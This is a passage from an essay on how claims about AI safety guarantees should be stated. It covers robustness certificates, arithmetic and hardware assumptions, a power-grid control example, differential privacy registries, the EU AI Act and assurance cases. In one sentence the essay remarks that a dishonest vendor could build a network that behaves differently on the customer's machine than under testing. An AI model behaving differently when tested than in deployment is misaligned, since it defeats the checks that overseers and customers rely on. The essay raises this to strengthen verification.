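| Arithmetic and hardware | 32-bit numbers, with every operation rounded to the nearest value and subnormal numbers kept | The customer can run test sums on the machine in question. |
| TCB | The verifier, which is an unverified Python program, the arithmetic library and the processor | An auditor can write a second verifier and compare the results. |
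| Checks | A proof checker for the main theorems, a review by hand for the new Python code, test sums for the machine | The auditor can repeat all three. |
| Version | Fingerprints of the network's weights, the verifier and the arithmetic library | The customer can recompute them. |
| Tests | A search for a nearby image with a different label, which found none | Anyone with the weights can try a stronger search. |

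The customer has the most influence over the line on arithmetic and could break the guarantee without noticing. Converting the network to 16-bit numbers to save memory invalidates the certificate. Replacing the rule that turns negative totals into zero with a smooth function such as the sigmoid also invalidates it, because the theorem covers only functions that a computer can calculate without rounding.

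Two short calculations catch some of these problems. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 distinguishes 32-bit from 64-bit arithmetic. Halving the smallest normal number and then doubling the result should restore the original, unless the machine replaces subnormal numbers with zero. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the machine follows the rules everywhere, since it may use a different routine for large layers, so the customer should run them with the same library and settings as the network. Tests on a regulator's computer would not be enough, because a dishonest vendor can build a network that behaves differently on the customer's.

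### "This AI system causes harm with probability below p"

For guaranteed-safe AI, the claim also has to describe the world model and the safety specification. Take an AI system that controls a regional power grid, with p equal to one in a million per year. Its developer could fill in only part of the claim today:

| Line | What the developer could write | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
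| Property | A list of harms, such as a power cut of more than an hour for 10,000 homes. Blank for harm in general. | The public and regulators can object to the list, but nobody can show that it is complete. |
| World model | Equations for the flow of electricity and limits for the equipment. Blank for how staff and customers react to the system. | Grid engineers can compare the equations with measurements. |
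| What the AI and attackers can do | The commands that the AI can send. Blank for what people do with its advice, if it also writes to staff. | A red team can look for other routes. |
| Arithmetic and hardware | The number formats and machines | The grid operator can run test sums and inspect the machines. |
| TCB | The proof checker, the sensors, the backup system and the world model itself | An auditor can compare the list with the installation. |
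| Checks | Reviews and measurements for ordinary operation. Blank for the model's error in situations that the AI itself brings about. | Nobody, at present |
| Version | Fingerprints of the AI, the world model and the specification, valid until one of them changes | The operator can recompute them. |
| Tests | Everyday predictions and attempted break-ins. Blank for p. | Engineers can repeat the tests, but nobody can measure p. |

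The missing entry under "Checks" is the most serious omission, because without a bound on the model's error, p describes only the model. Operating experience can't supply that bound, since disasters this rare would take far too long to observe in the numbers needed to estimate their rate.

The developer could instead publish a smaller claim, for example that the controller never sends a command that the standard equations and the latest measurements predict would overload a power line. Engineers can check the equations, the sensors and the controller separately, and one such command would refute the claim. The claim doesn't cover sabotage or bad advice to staff, so it doesn't limit harm in general. But an operator can use it and add other protections for what it omits.

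### What full claims cost

A patient deciding whether to trust the hospital won't read eight lines about random bytes and interpreters. If only experts can understand the claim, most people still have to take someone's word for it. Near and colleagues propose certification for this reason, and suggest that a future standard define several levels of protection, perhaps like NIST's three levels for proving a person's identity online. The patient could then read one sentence and a level, and an auditor could read the full claim.

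A vendor could also use a long list of assumptions to avoid responsibility. It could assume perfect hardware, honest staff and no unusual data, then blame the customer when any of these assumptions fails. This is harder to do if the line on checks states who must check each assumption. Readers can then see that a claim with many unchecked assumptions is weak.

Stricter claims also make a product look worse. Murray's verifier lost more than half of its certificates for small photographs once it allowed for worst-case rounding, so a vendor who accounts for rounding may lose a sale to a competitor who ignores it. A hospital whose guarantee covers all of a patient's visits has to quote a larger epsilon than one whose guarantee covers a single visit, even if both add the same noise. Honest vendors are at a disadvantage unless buyers or regulators require everyone to report the same details.

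### What rules and standards require

The closest thing DP has to a common form is a proposed public registry. *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a NIST draft by Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard format for describing how an organisation uses DP. The draft was open for comment until December 2025. A widely used list by Damien Desfontaines already gives the privacy parameters of many real systems, but *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) criticises the list for leaving out several factors that readers need to fully understand a system. A registry can encourage openness, but the draft doesn't oblige anyone to contribute.

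The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which the EU is phasing in. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and to be as resilient as possible to faults in themselves or their surroundings. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the hardware the system needs.

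Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep for the authorities. The documentation includes software versions, the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and signed and dated test reports.

The Act therefore requires providers to state some assumptions about deployment. It covers the lines on versions and tests well, and the line on hardware in part. A provider who knows that 16-bit arithmetic invalidates a robustness certificate would probably have to tell users, because this is a foreseeable circumstance. But these provisions don't require providers to state the model behind a proof, the number format or a list of trusted components. Article 15 leaves methods of measuring robustness to later benchmarks, so more detailed requirements would have to come from those benchmarks or from technical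 standards.

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. ISO/IEC 15026-2, the international standard for the broader category of assurance cases, requires a claim, an argument, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind it. The standard is the closest match to a full claim, and it applies to any kind of system. However, its 2011 edition sets requirements only for the structure and contents of an assurance case, not for their quality. A developer could meet the requirement for explicit assumptions by writing "the world model is accurate" without ever having checked it.
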